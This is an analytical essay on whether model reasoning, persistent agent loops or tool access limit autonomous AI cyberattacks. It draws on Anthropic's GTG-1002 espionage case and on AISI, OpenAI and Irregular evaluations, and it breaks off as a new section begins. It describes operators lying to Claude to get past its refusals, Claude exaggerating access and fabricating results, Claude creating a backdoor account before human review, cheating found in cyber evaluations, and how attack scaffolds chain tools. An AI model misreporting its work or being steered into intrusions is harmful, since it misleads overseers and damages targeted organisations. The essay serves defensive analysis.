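# What limits autonomous cyberattacks by AI agents: reasoning, persistent loops or tool access

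## What are the three capabilities, and when is one of them the constraint?

A cyberattack on an organisation's network is usually a long series of small steps. The attacker finds out which machines the organisation runs, looks for a weakness in one of them, gets in, collects passwords, moves on to other machines and copies the data. For decades, people have used programs to automate single steps, such as scanning a range of addresses, and have done the rest themselves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of that remaining work. Security researchers use them, with the owner's permission, to find flaws in systems before anyone else does. Criminals and intelligence services also use them to break into systems.

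In early experiments, language models mostly gave advice that a person carried out. An *agent* is a language model running in a program that lets it take actions itself, see the results and choose the next action. Defenders and policymakers need to know what limits these agents, because a limit in the model calls for different measures than a limit in the software around it.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the best-known account of what an attacking agent needs. The company reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its AI model, Claude, to carry out most of an espionage operation. Anthropic attributed this to three features of AI models that had been absent or much less developed a year earlier: intelligence, agency and tools. It said that each phase of the attack required all three.

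If an attack needs all three capabilities, removing any one will stop it, but adding more of one will not necessarily help. A single campaign cannot show whether it would. By Anthropic's account, all three had improved over the same year, so we cannot tell from the result how much each contributed.

### Intelligence, agency and tools

Anthropic used "intelligence" to mean a model's general ability to follow complex instructions and understand context, along with specific skills, especially writing software. In an attack, this capability, more plainly called "reasoning", lets the model read the output of an unfamiliar system, judge where the system might be weak, and work out how to test that judgment.

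Anthropic described agency as a model's ability to run in loops, chain tasks together and make decisions with only occasional human input. A language model by itself takes in text, produces text and stops. The loop comes from the *scaffold* (also called a harness), the program around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. In the *agent loop*, the model picks an action, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and the model picks again. Agency therefore depends partly on the model, which has to stay on task for hundreds of turns, and partly on the scaffold, which is ordinary software that somebody has written.

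That software can be very simple. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes agents as typically just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The guide distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of steps in advance and the model fills in each one. The difference matters for attacks because nobody can specify in advance which steps an intrusion into an unknown network will require, or how many.

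Memory becomes a problem in a long loop because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*. In the usual design, the scaffold records instructions, reasoning, actions and results, and gives the model the whole record at every turn. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, call this record a scratchpad and treat it as the agent's working memory. It grows with each action and eventually no longer fits in the context window.

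Engineers have two main remedies, which Anthropic documents separately. *Context compaction* replaces earlier parts of a run with a summary so that the run can continue past the limit of the context window, but it loses whatever the summary leaves out. *Persistent memory* stores records outside the window, such as notes or a database, which the agent can read later in the same run or in a new one. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, Claude can create, read, update and delete files that remain available between sessions. Without persistent memory, as Anthropic put it in a post that VentureBeat quoted, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". An intrusion that lasts several days needs a remedy of this kind.

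How long the loop can run also depends on money. Developers measure text in tokens, which are word fragments, and the *token budget* is the total a model may read and write in one run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It draws on cyber tests that allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a short, self-contained exercise and up to 100 million per attempt at a long attack on a simulated network. In the paper's main experiment, the smallest context window among the models was 200,000 tokens, and the scaffold began to compact once the running text passed 130,000.

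Tools let a model act through the text it writes. When a model makes a *tool call*, it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its inputs. The scaffold runs the tool and returns the output as text. Anthropic gives password crackers and network scanners as examples of tools for cyberattacks. An agent can do a lot with only a few tools. Bouchari and colleagues gave their agents two, one for running commands in a terminal and one for writing and running small programs. Through a terminal, an agent can use any software installed on the machine.

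The design of a tool can matter as much as its presence. While building an agent for software repairs, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the model made mistakes with relative file paths after moving to another folder. They changed the tool to always require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. Someone observing the first version might well have blamed the model's reasoning.

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is an open standard for connecting a model to outside tools and data. Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom connector, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. MCP's documentation compares it to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same type of plug. MCP standardises the connection, but the model and the programs at either end must keep track of information between calls. The July specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), removed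 the sessions that earlier versions kept open between a model's application and a tool. A tool that must carry something over from one call to the next can issue a label, which the model passes back with its next request.

### One turn of the loop

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages. *Reconnaissance* is the mapping of the target's machines, services and login systems. *Exploitation* is the use of a flaw to gain access. *Credential theft* is the collection of passwords and digital keys, which allow *lateral movement* from one compromised machine to others in the same network. *Data theft*, or exfiltration, is often the purpose of the intrusion. Anthropic's full report divides the campaign similarly but adds phases for choosing targets and for documentation. The stages don't have to happen strictly in order, because each new machine can require more reconnaissance.

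Suppose an agent doing reconnaissance in an authorised test has just found a service it had not encountered before on one of the machines. The scaffold assembles the text for the next turn, which includes the goal, the rules of the test, a summary of earlier work and the latest output. From this text, the model generates a guess, for example that the service is an old version with a known weakness, and a tool call to check the version. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the output, a line of text with a version number, to the record. The agent may also note the machine, service and version in a file. Then the next turn begins.

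The model came up with the conjecture and a way to test it, but it needed the tool to run the test on the machine. Memory may not help until much later, for instance if the agent finds a password on another machine two hundred turns on and uses its note about this service to connect the two.

The result of a tool call also gives the agent evidence of whether its last action worked. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, agents need such "ground truth" from the environment at each step, and errors can compound when an agent works on its own. If the model misreads a failed login as successful, every later turn builds on the mistake.

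Researchers seldom study any of this on live networks. A *capture-the-flag task* (CTF) is a self-contained security exercise in which a player finds a hidden string, the flag. A *cyber range* is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks of many steps. Bouchari and colleagues use CTFs as stand-ins for real attacks because they are cheap, safe and repeatable, but many CTFs exercise only one or two skills. A task with a single web server, for example, involves little lateral movement. Ranges are closer to a whole intrusion, but they cost more and there are fewer of them. McFadyen and colleagues used data from 71 CTFs and one range, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps.

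### When is a capability the constraint?

Let S(M, L, T) be the probability that an agent achieves its goal, where M stands for the model, L for the length of the run and the memory that supports it, and T for the tools. Now improve one of the three and leave the others alone. With M′ for a better model, L′ for longer runs or better memory, and T′ for better tools, the three gains are:

- S(M′, L, T) − S(M, L, T)
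- S(M, L′, T) − S(M, L, T)
- S(M, L, T′) − S(M, L, T)

The *binding constraint* is the capability with the largest gain. The most direct evidence about these gains comes from *ablations*, experiments that add or remove one component to measure what it contributes.

The definition doesn't fix the size of an "improvement", because the three capabilities have no common unit. Whoever makes the comparison has to choose it. No formula can settle whether moving to the next model generation is a bigger step than multiplying the token budget by ten, or than adding a web browser. It is therefore sensible to compare improvements that an attacker could actually obtain and afford, and to state which improvements they are.

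An experiment by Bouchari and colleagues fits the definition unusually well. They gave an agent with a simple scaffold three runs at each of 30 web-based CTFs, which covered 14 kinds of vulnerability, with at most 50 turns a run. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the model, the agent solved 9 of the 30 at least once. With GPT-5 and the same scaffold and tools, it solved 19. The researchers then kept GPT-5 and improved the scaffold, first adding a component that judged each proposed action before the agent took it, then another that explored the target and drew up a plan. The agent still solved 19 tasks after each change.

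On that measure the model was the constraint and the scaffold contributed nothing. The scaffold did affect how often the agent succeeded. Over 90 runs each, GPT-5 succeeded in 45 with the simple scaffold, 50 with a judge added, and 53 with both a judge and a planner. Better organisation made the agent more dependable on tasks it could already solve. The success rate matters to an attacker who expects a single chance, while the first measure matters to one who can keep trying and needs to get in only once.

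The experiment used only 30 tasks. GPT-4.1 never ran in the better scaffolds, so the results cannot show whether planning would have helped a weaker model more. Both models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

The agents failed at the 11 unsolved tasks for different reasons. Some tasks required cross-site scripting, which means making a web page run a script in a visitor's browser. The planner recognised the flaw in every one of these, but the agents had no browser to carry out the attack. Tools were the constraint here, and a more capable model in the same set-up would probably have failed too. Other tasks involved flaws in an application's business logic, where each piece of the software works as designed but the sequence of steps permits something it should not. The agents looked for standard technical faults and missed these flaws, and a browser would not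 have helped.

So the limiting capability depends on the task, and an average over many tasks can hide this. The three capabilities are useful to distinguish, but they aren't fully separate, so it may also be unclear which one caused a failure. Bouchari and colleagues found this kind of failure with blind SQL injection, a technique that extracts information from a database piece by piece through indirect signs. The growing record of the attack took up much of the context window, and the model's reasoning then got worse. This could count as a failure of memory or of reasoning, because either a larger window or a model that reasons better when the window is crowded might have prevented it.

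Which capability is the constraint can also change with the model generation. A weak model that can't find a new approach gains nothing from another million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models they tested on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, stopped improving at smaller token budgets than later models, which generally kept improving as the budget grew. The two oldest were Opus 4 and GPT-5. They also interpreted the oldest model's early plateau on The Last Ones as a sign that it had hit a capability floor. Once a model is good enough to use a long run, the length of the run can become the constraint, and an evaluation with a small budget will then understate what the model can do.

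According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, scaffolds also become outdated as models improve, because they encode assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, tended to wrap up its work early as it neared the end of its context window, so the engineers added resets to the scaffold. A component built for one model's weakness may be of little use to the next model, so ablation results from last year's model may not hold for this year's.

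Which capability is the constraint also depends on the attacker. A state agency can employ programmers to build a scaffold, pay for very long runs, and buy or write special tools. If its attack still fails, the model is a likely constraint. A lone criminal with the same model may lack the money for long runs or the skill to connect tools to it. McFadyen and colleagues draw a similar distinction for token budgets, where performance at high budgets indicates what well-resourced actors could achieve and performance at low budgets bears on misuse by people with fewer resources. Some attackers may also have no access to the strongest commercial models and have to use an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so M itself is different for them.

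### Thirty-two steps

Two of the capabilities are *complements* when improving one increases the gain from improving the other. For example, M and L are complements when S(M′, L′, T) − S(M′, L, T) is greater than S(M, L′, T) − S(M, L, T), meaning that longer runs raise S more for the better model. Anthropic's statement that every phase required all three capabilities suggests an extreme case, in which the lack of any one makes the others useless.

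The probabilities in this example are invented and don't describe any actual agent. Suppose an attack has 32 consecutive steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at each one.

If an agent gets one try per step and succeeds at each step 80% of the time, its chance of completing the 32-step chain is 0.8^32, or about 0.08%.

Now suppose the agent can try each step up to three times and notices every failure. A step then fails only if all three tries fail, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Each step succeeds 99.2% of the time, and the chain succeeds about 77% of the time, even though the agent is no better at any single try.

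Suppose instead that the agent notices only half of its failures. When it misses one, it carries on as if the step had worked, and the attack fails. The agent makes a second try only if the first fails (probability 0.2) and it notices (probability 0.5), so the probability of a second try is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The probability of a third is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The chance of success per step is therefore 0.8 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01), or 88.8%, and the chance of completing all 32 steps is about 2.2%.

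| Tries per step | Failures noticed | Success per step | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | makes no difference | 80% | 0.08% |
| up to 3 | none | 80% | 0.08% |
| up to 3 | half | 88.8% | 2.2% |
| up to 3 | nine in ten | 97.0% | 38% |
| up to 3 | all | 99.2% | 77% |
| no limit | half | 88.9% | 2.3% |

Persistence and the ability to recognise failure are therefore useless without each other, but together they take the chain from almost certain failure to probable success. The last row shows that an agent that misses half its failures gains almost nothing from unlimited tries, because it so often doesn't know it should try again.

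The same model shows that persistence and a higher success rate per try can shift from complements to substitutes. If the agent notices every failure, allowing three tries per step instead of one raises its chance of completing the chain by about 77 percentage points when each try succeeds 80% of the time. The gain grows to 93 points at a 90% success rate, but falls to 27 at 99%, because an agent with one try per step would already complete the chain 72% of the time. Persistence therefore helps most when an agent is good enough to succeed on a second try but still often needs one.

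Whether an agent notices a failure depends partly on the model's judgement and partly on its tools, since some failures are obvious and others look like success. A refused login is hard to mistake for success, but stolen passwords that no longer work can seem valid until someone tries them. Anthropic reported that in the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that turned out not to work.

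McFadyen and colleagues tested something close to this outside cybersecurity. They let models submit answers repeatedly, and after each submission told them either whether it was correct or nothing useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, repeated submission added 25.2 percentage points with the correctness signal and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, it added 16.0 points with the signal and 12.7 without it, a smaller but still significant difference. On the other three benchmarks, the signal had no significant effect on eventual success. So recognizing failure seems to matter a great deal for some tasks and little for others, as one would expect if some tasks let the model check its own work. The comparison left out the cyber tasks, because their data came only from runs in which the models learned whether they had succeeded. A real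 target doesn't provide that signal, so results from those runs may overstate how well an agent would do if it had to judge for itself.

The 32-step chain simplifies real attacks in four ways. First, it treats tries as independent, but a model that fails because it does not understand a system will often fail the same way again. If every retry repeated the first failure, the chain's success rate would stay at 0.08% however many tries the agent had. Second, it allows only one route. A real network may offer several, and an agent that can abandon a dead end and try another route will do better than these figures. Third, it treats every unnoticed failure as fatal, although an agent might discover the mistake ten steps later and go back. Fourth, it ignores the drawbacks of retrying. On a live network, each retry takes time and uses tokens, and defenders watch for signs such as repeated failed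 logins.

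## What did the first reported AI-run espionage campaign depend on?

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, named the group behind it GTG-1002 and published its findings two months later. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, and lied to the model about the purpose of the work so that it would not refuse. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work and people did the rest.

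Only a handful of the 30 attempts succeeded. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) records Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, confirming this under oath at a hearing in December 2025. Anthropic has not explained the failures. The targets' defences may have held, or the model may have missed a way in. Some attempts may have been unfinished, since Anthropic noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and spent the next ten days closing accounts. No one knows how often a team of human hackers would have got into the same networks.

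### What Claude did, and what it got wrong

After an operator entered a target, Claude did most of the technical work. It catalogued the target's services, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested exploit code, and tried stolen credentials to learn which systems they opened. At one technology company, it searched databases, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by value as intelligence. Anthropic judged data collection the most autonomous stage.

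Ordinary scripts have long been able to scan a network or try a list of passwords. They are much worse at deciding which of several hundred services is worth attacking, or at writing an exploit for a particular flaw. If Anthropic's account is right, the model's reasoning made a difference in these two tasks.

The reasoning was also unreliable. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as critical discoveries. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it also reported successes it had not had. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, telling the Wall Street Journal that Claude "would exaggerate its access and capabilities" and that this was why people had to review its work.

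Anthropic published no count of these errors. According to the full report, Claude "frequently" overstated findings and "occasionally" fabricated data. Graham testified that it hallucinated frequently, but Anthropic's shorter public summary says it did so occasionally. These descriptions could fit an error rate of one false claim in five or one in a hundred, which would make for very different attackers.

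### The program that kept it going

The attackers built a scaffold, which Anthropic calls a framework, around Claude Code. The scaffold divided an attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or checking credentials, and gave each job to a sub-agent, a separate instance of Claude. It also kept a record of how far each attack had got and what the agents had found, which it used to move attacks from one phase to the next and to combine results from many sessions. Several attacks could run at once because each target had its own context.

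Claude kept part of the campaign's records itself, in structured text files that listed the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had taken, and the progress of the attack. An attack could therefore stop and resume days later without an operator having to reconstruct what had happened, and one operator could take over from another. Anthropic also saw signs that the group gave other teams its access to some networks for longer-term spying.

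Anthropic's report doesn't settle how much of the attack was planned by Claude and how much by the program around it. It describes Claude as an orchestration system that broke attacks into tasks, but also as an "execution engine" that performed specific actions while the surrounding program managed the phases. If Claude did the planning, the campaign relied heavily on the model's reasoning. If programmers had fixed the sequence of phases in advance, the system was closer to a workflow, and a weaker model might have managed more of it. Both descriptions could be accurate if the program fixed the phases and Claude chose the steps within each one.

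In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said that building the framework was the hardest part of the entire system and that people had done it. Once it was built, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

### Ordinary tools, custom connections

The tools were mostly open-source programs that security testers use every day: network scanners, password crackers, and software for attacking databases and analysing compiled programs. The group connected them to Claude through MCP servers. Anthropic lists servers for running commands on dedicated machines, operating a web browser, analysing code, running tests and confirming that an exploit had worked. The lack of a browser had stopped Bouchari and colleagues' agents on the cross-site scripting tasks. The group's own programming went into integrating the tools, and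 Anthropic found little reliance on custom malware.

Even the integration may have required little original work. Ready-made software for automating security tests through MCP was easy to find, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. CyberScoop, however, said that building the connections took coding expertise and planning. If The Stack is right, linking any one tool to the model would have been fairly easy, and most of the difficulty Klein described probably lay in coordinating many agents over several days.

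### Hours of work and minutes of review

People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials for lateral movement, and which data to take and keep. Anthropic estimated that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

| | Exploiting a vulnerability | Extracting a database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's work | Found a flaw, wrote and tested an exploit, got in and explored internal services | Logged in with stolen credentials, copied account data, created a backdoor account and sorted the results |
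| Claude's time | 1–4 hours | 2–6 hours |
| Operator's work | Reviewed the findings and approved the exploitation | Reviewed the findings and approved the final choice of data |
| Operator's time | 2–10 minutes | 5–20 minutes |

If longer runs had longer reviews, people supplied 3–5% of the total time in these examples, well below the 10–20% of effort that Anthropic estimated for people overall. Choosing targets, validating results and keeping the system running might explain the difference. The 80–90% figure refers to tactical work, so it presumably also leaves out building the framework, which Klein described as the most demanding job.

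The examples also allow a rough estimate of the time people spent on approvals. If each target needed four to six decisions, and each decision took two to 20 minutes, approvals would have taken between eight minutes and two hours per target, or between four and 60 hours for all 30. One person could do that in less than two working weeks, which fits Graham's preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under a single operator. For 3,000 targets, the same approvals would take between 400 and 6,000 hours. Approval time therefore probably didn't hold this campaign back, but it would have seriously limited a much larger one.

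Anthropic's evidence doesn't fully explain why people kept these decisions. One reason was that they could not trust Claude's claims, as Klein said. But discovery could have political consequences, so a spy agency may also want a person to decide whether to break into a foreign government's network, however reliable its software is. A better model would remove only the need to check its claims. The approvals also didn't cover every risky action. In the database example, Claude created a backdoor account before the operator's only review.

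### The dispute over the report

Many security researchers were unimpressed. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing defences could already detect them. He also complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as domain names and file signatures that other organisations can use to check whether the same attacker has been in their networks. The Stack noted that Anthropic had named none of the open-source tools. It contrasted this with an October 2025 report that did include indicators, in which the security company Volexity described another group it believed was using language models. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the technology site BleepingComputer asked for technical details of the attacks and got no answer.

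Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This partly answers the complaint that defenders got nothing they could use, but it doesn't help outsiders check how much of the work Claude did. Publishing the indicators wouldn't have helped much with that either, because they can reveal an intrusion but not who or what chose each step.

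Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks. But she noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated, which could have been done with ordinary tools, or how often people had intervened. Other researchers doubted at the time that agents automated attacks much better than decades-old hacking tools, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

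Anthropic inferred Claude's autonomy partly from the speed of the operation. This is weak evidence, because a high rate of requests shows that software was sending them, but a conventional program with a fixed plan could send them just as quickly. The rate Anthropic first reported was also hundreds of times too high. The day after publication, it corrected "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often multiple per second.

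Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic also sells Claude, so a report that Claude can do the work of ten hackers is in some ways an advertisement. But LeCun's employer was a competitor, and the report includes much that reflects poorly on Anthropic, including the fabricated results and the days of misuse before anyone noticed. Anthropic's interests are a good reason to want independent evidence, but there is very little. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists more than 20 techniques from the campaign but cites the same single source for all of them.

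The attribution to China also rests on Anthropic's evidence. Klein and Graham cited overlaps with the infrastructure of earlier Chinese operations, a familiar set of targets, and operators who worked office hours and took Chinese holidays off. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

### Orchestration and fabricated results

Anthropic concluded that cyber capabilities increasingly come from orchestrating commodity resources rather than from technical innovation. GTG-1002's capabilities plausibly did come from such orchestration, since Graham testified that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques, and its tools were available to anyone. But human attackers have long relied on known techniques and common tools too, so the lack of innovation doesn't show that anything has changed or that orchestration previously limited attackers.

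Anthropic also warned that less experienced groups with fewer resources could now run attacks on this scale. This is hard to reconcile with Klein's remark that the framework was the hardest part to build. If it took a well-funded state group to build one, the barrier had moved from knowing how to hack to knowing how to build the system, and it could still be high. But software can be copied, and a group that buys or steals a working framework avoids most of the cost of developing it. The warning is therefore more convincing as a prediction about what happens once such frameworks spread.

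The other conclusion was that fabricated results remain an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. False reports of success are unnoticed failures like those that ruined the 32-step chain. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* suggested that the need to test and validate AI output may constrain attackers, who have the same trouble trusting it as defenders do.

Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. A program can test whether a password works and record the result without relying on the model's account. It can check a claim to have entered a system in much the same way. Deciding whether a document is a valuable secret or something the target published years ago takes more judgement, although a web search might help. So a better scaffold could remove part of the obstacle Anthropic attributed to the model, without any change to the model.

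The amount of checking Anthropic describes is also hard to reconcile with the time it took. Graham said that operators had to spend more time carefully validating all claimed results. Yet in the worked examples, they spent as little as two minutes reviewing an hour or more of Claude's work. That is long enough to read a summary and approve a recommendation, but hardly long enough to verify the findings. Either the operators validated results outside these reviews, or they accepted much of Claude's work without checking it. If they left much of it unchecked, fabricated results may have hindered them less than Anthropic's conclusion implies, or may have contributed to the many failed intrusions.

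### What one case can show about the constraint

The campaign provides a single value of S(M, L, T), the probability of success defined earlier. That value was above zero, which means that a 2025 model with common tools and human approval could get into some well-resourced organisations without new techniques or custom malware. Finding the binding constraint requires comparing several values of S, so this campaign alone cannot identify it.

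The attackers' choice of model may indicate what the campaign depended on. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that a Chinese state group would use a commercial American service, where the provider was likely to detect it, when it could have built something privately. Graham said the group needed Claude because American models were the best available. If he is right, the attackers took a serious risk of exposure to get better reasoning, which suggests that they considered the quality of the model a constraint. Saade also suggested that the group wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. If so, the choice of Claude is little evidence of what the attack required.

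Anthropic compared the campaign with an operation it had uncovered in June 2025, in which people directed the work much more closely. The comparison shows that automation had increased, but it can't isolate the cause because the earlier attacker had started with internal access through compromised VPNs (private connections into a network) and had not used the same framework.

Anthropic has since published an analysis of misuse up to March 2026 that covers 13,873 actions and 482 distinct techniques, and Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes another espionage group that used AI to automate its operations. Such records show which techniques attackers use with AI, but they don't automatically show how much the model contributed to the results. To learn that for GTG-1002, researchers would have to run the same framework and tools with a weaker or stronger model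 against the same kind of network, which they can do on a cyber range.

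## How much does a stronger model change on its own?

Researchers measure the gain from a better model, S(M′, L, T) − S(M, L, T), by running two models with the same scaffold, tools and token budget and comparing their success rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023 and has published some of the most careful results of this kind. OpenAI and several security companies have compared newer models in similar ways.

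### Time horizons

AISI's main comparison uses its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find a weakness in a system and exploit it. In some tasks the model attacks a web application, and in others it works out what a compiled program does. Every model gets the same simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task.

AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Models generally succeed less often at tasks that take people longer, so AISI can summarise a model's results as a length of task. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, focuses on the *80% time horizon*, the length of task, measured in expert time, at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For tasks of this kind, Anthropic's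 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, though the model itself may need more or less time to complete them.

AISI then fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in late 2024. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

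Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview came about six months after Sonnet 4.5, so if Sonnet 4.5 was on the faster trend, Mythos Preview should have had a horizon of about 40 minutes. Instead, it solved every task in the suite that would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its blog had no newer estimate by late November 2026.

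The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend much on any one model. When AISI left out each earlier model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, using time-horizon data from the non-profit METR. A separate security study by the research firm Lyptus found a somewhat slower pace. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm used 291 tasks and ten human experts, and estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

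### Where the measure runs out

Only six tasks in AISI's suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. AISI has few human timings for these six, so one slow or fast expert could shift the results considerably. A bigger problem is that the best models hardly ever fail. To estimate a model's 80% horizon, AISI needs tasks long enough to bring its success rate down to 80%. Mythos Preview succeeded at all the long tasks, so any horizon for it is a guess about tasks outside the suite.

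GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks on every attempt. It also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap, so the length of the run was the constraint on that task. AISI keeps the cap because the models succeed so often without it that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the cap probably hides part of their advantage over older ones.

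A larger token budget can also improve results as much as a newer model. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That increase is 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the study's rate.

In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Any shortcuts that AISI counted as successes would raise the horizons, and a more capable model may be better at finding shortcuts.

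### Expert-level exercises

AISI's capture-the-flag results are easier to interpret because they are simple success rates at four levels of difficulty. Success at the apprentice level, the second lowest, rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The department describes expert-level tasks as requiring up to ten years of experience. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

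Better models may not explain the whole rise from zero to 73% on expert-level tasks. AISI's chart of those tasks starts with models from August 2025, which could all use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Earlier models appear only in a chart of easier tasks, where they could use up to 2.5 million. If AISI also gave the earlier models the smaller budget on the expert-level tasks, the rise reflects a gain in L as well as M. Comparisons among the models since August 2025 don't have this problem.

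AISI reported "continued" progress by Mythos Preview on CTFs and "significant" progress on multi-step simulated attacks. A better model may therefore help more with a whole intrusion than its CTF scores suggest.

### Turning flaws into working exploits

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it compared the model's ability to write exploits with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the tests, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed it, but no working example of an attack. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps and full marks if it runs code of its own choosing in any of five attempts.

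According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because the model may have learned about these older flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the target flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to run its code.

OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far fewer tokens. Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol is the older model, so it is also unlikely to have memorised the 20 flaws, which makes comparing the two models more informative than the perfect score.

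noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of OpenAI's published figures, notes that Astra's score dropped from 100% to 39% on the newer flaws. It is tempting to attribute the missing 61 points to memorisation. But the newer flaws may simply be harder, and the scores may not be comparable, because ExploitBench gives partial credit and OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of running arbitrary code.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in Astra's reputation, so outside tests are useful. Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive skills, worked with OpenAI to run GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on its own tests. One of these, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 and Astra 86. The tests also include CyScenarioBench, which contains complete multi-stage attacks, and the Atomic Challenges, which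 are short, well-defined tasks.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evading detection | 51% | 52% |

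GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, so Irregular evidently didn't predict which challenges this model would find difficult. Success on the Easy challenges more than quadrupled with Astra, but it was no better at evading detection and still couldn't solve any Elite challenges, so an attacker who needed either of those would have gained almost nothing from the new model.

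### A network with no planted route

The most recent comparison gave the largest difference. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with modern protections and did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The models' goal was to take control of the company's research systems, and they received no instructions on how to do it.

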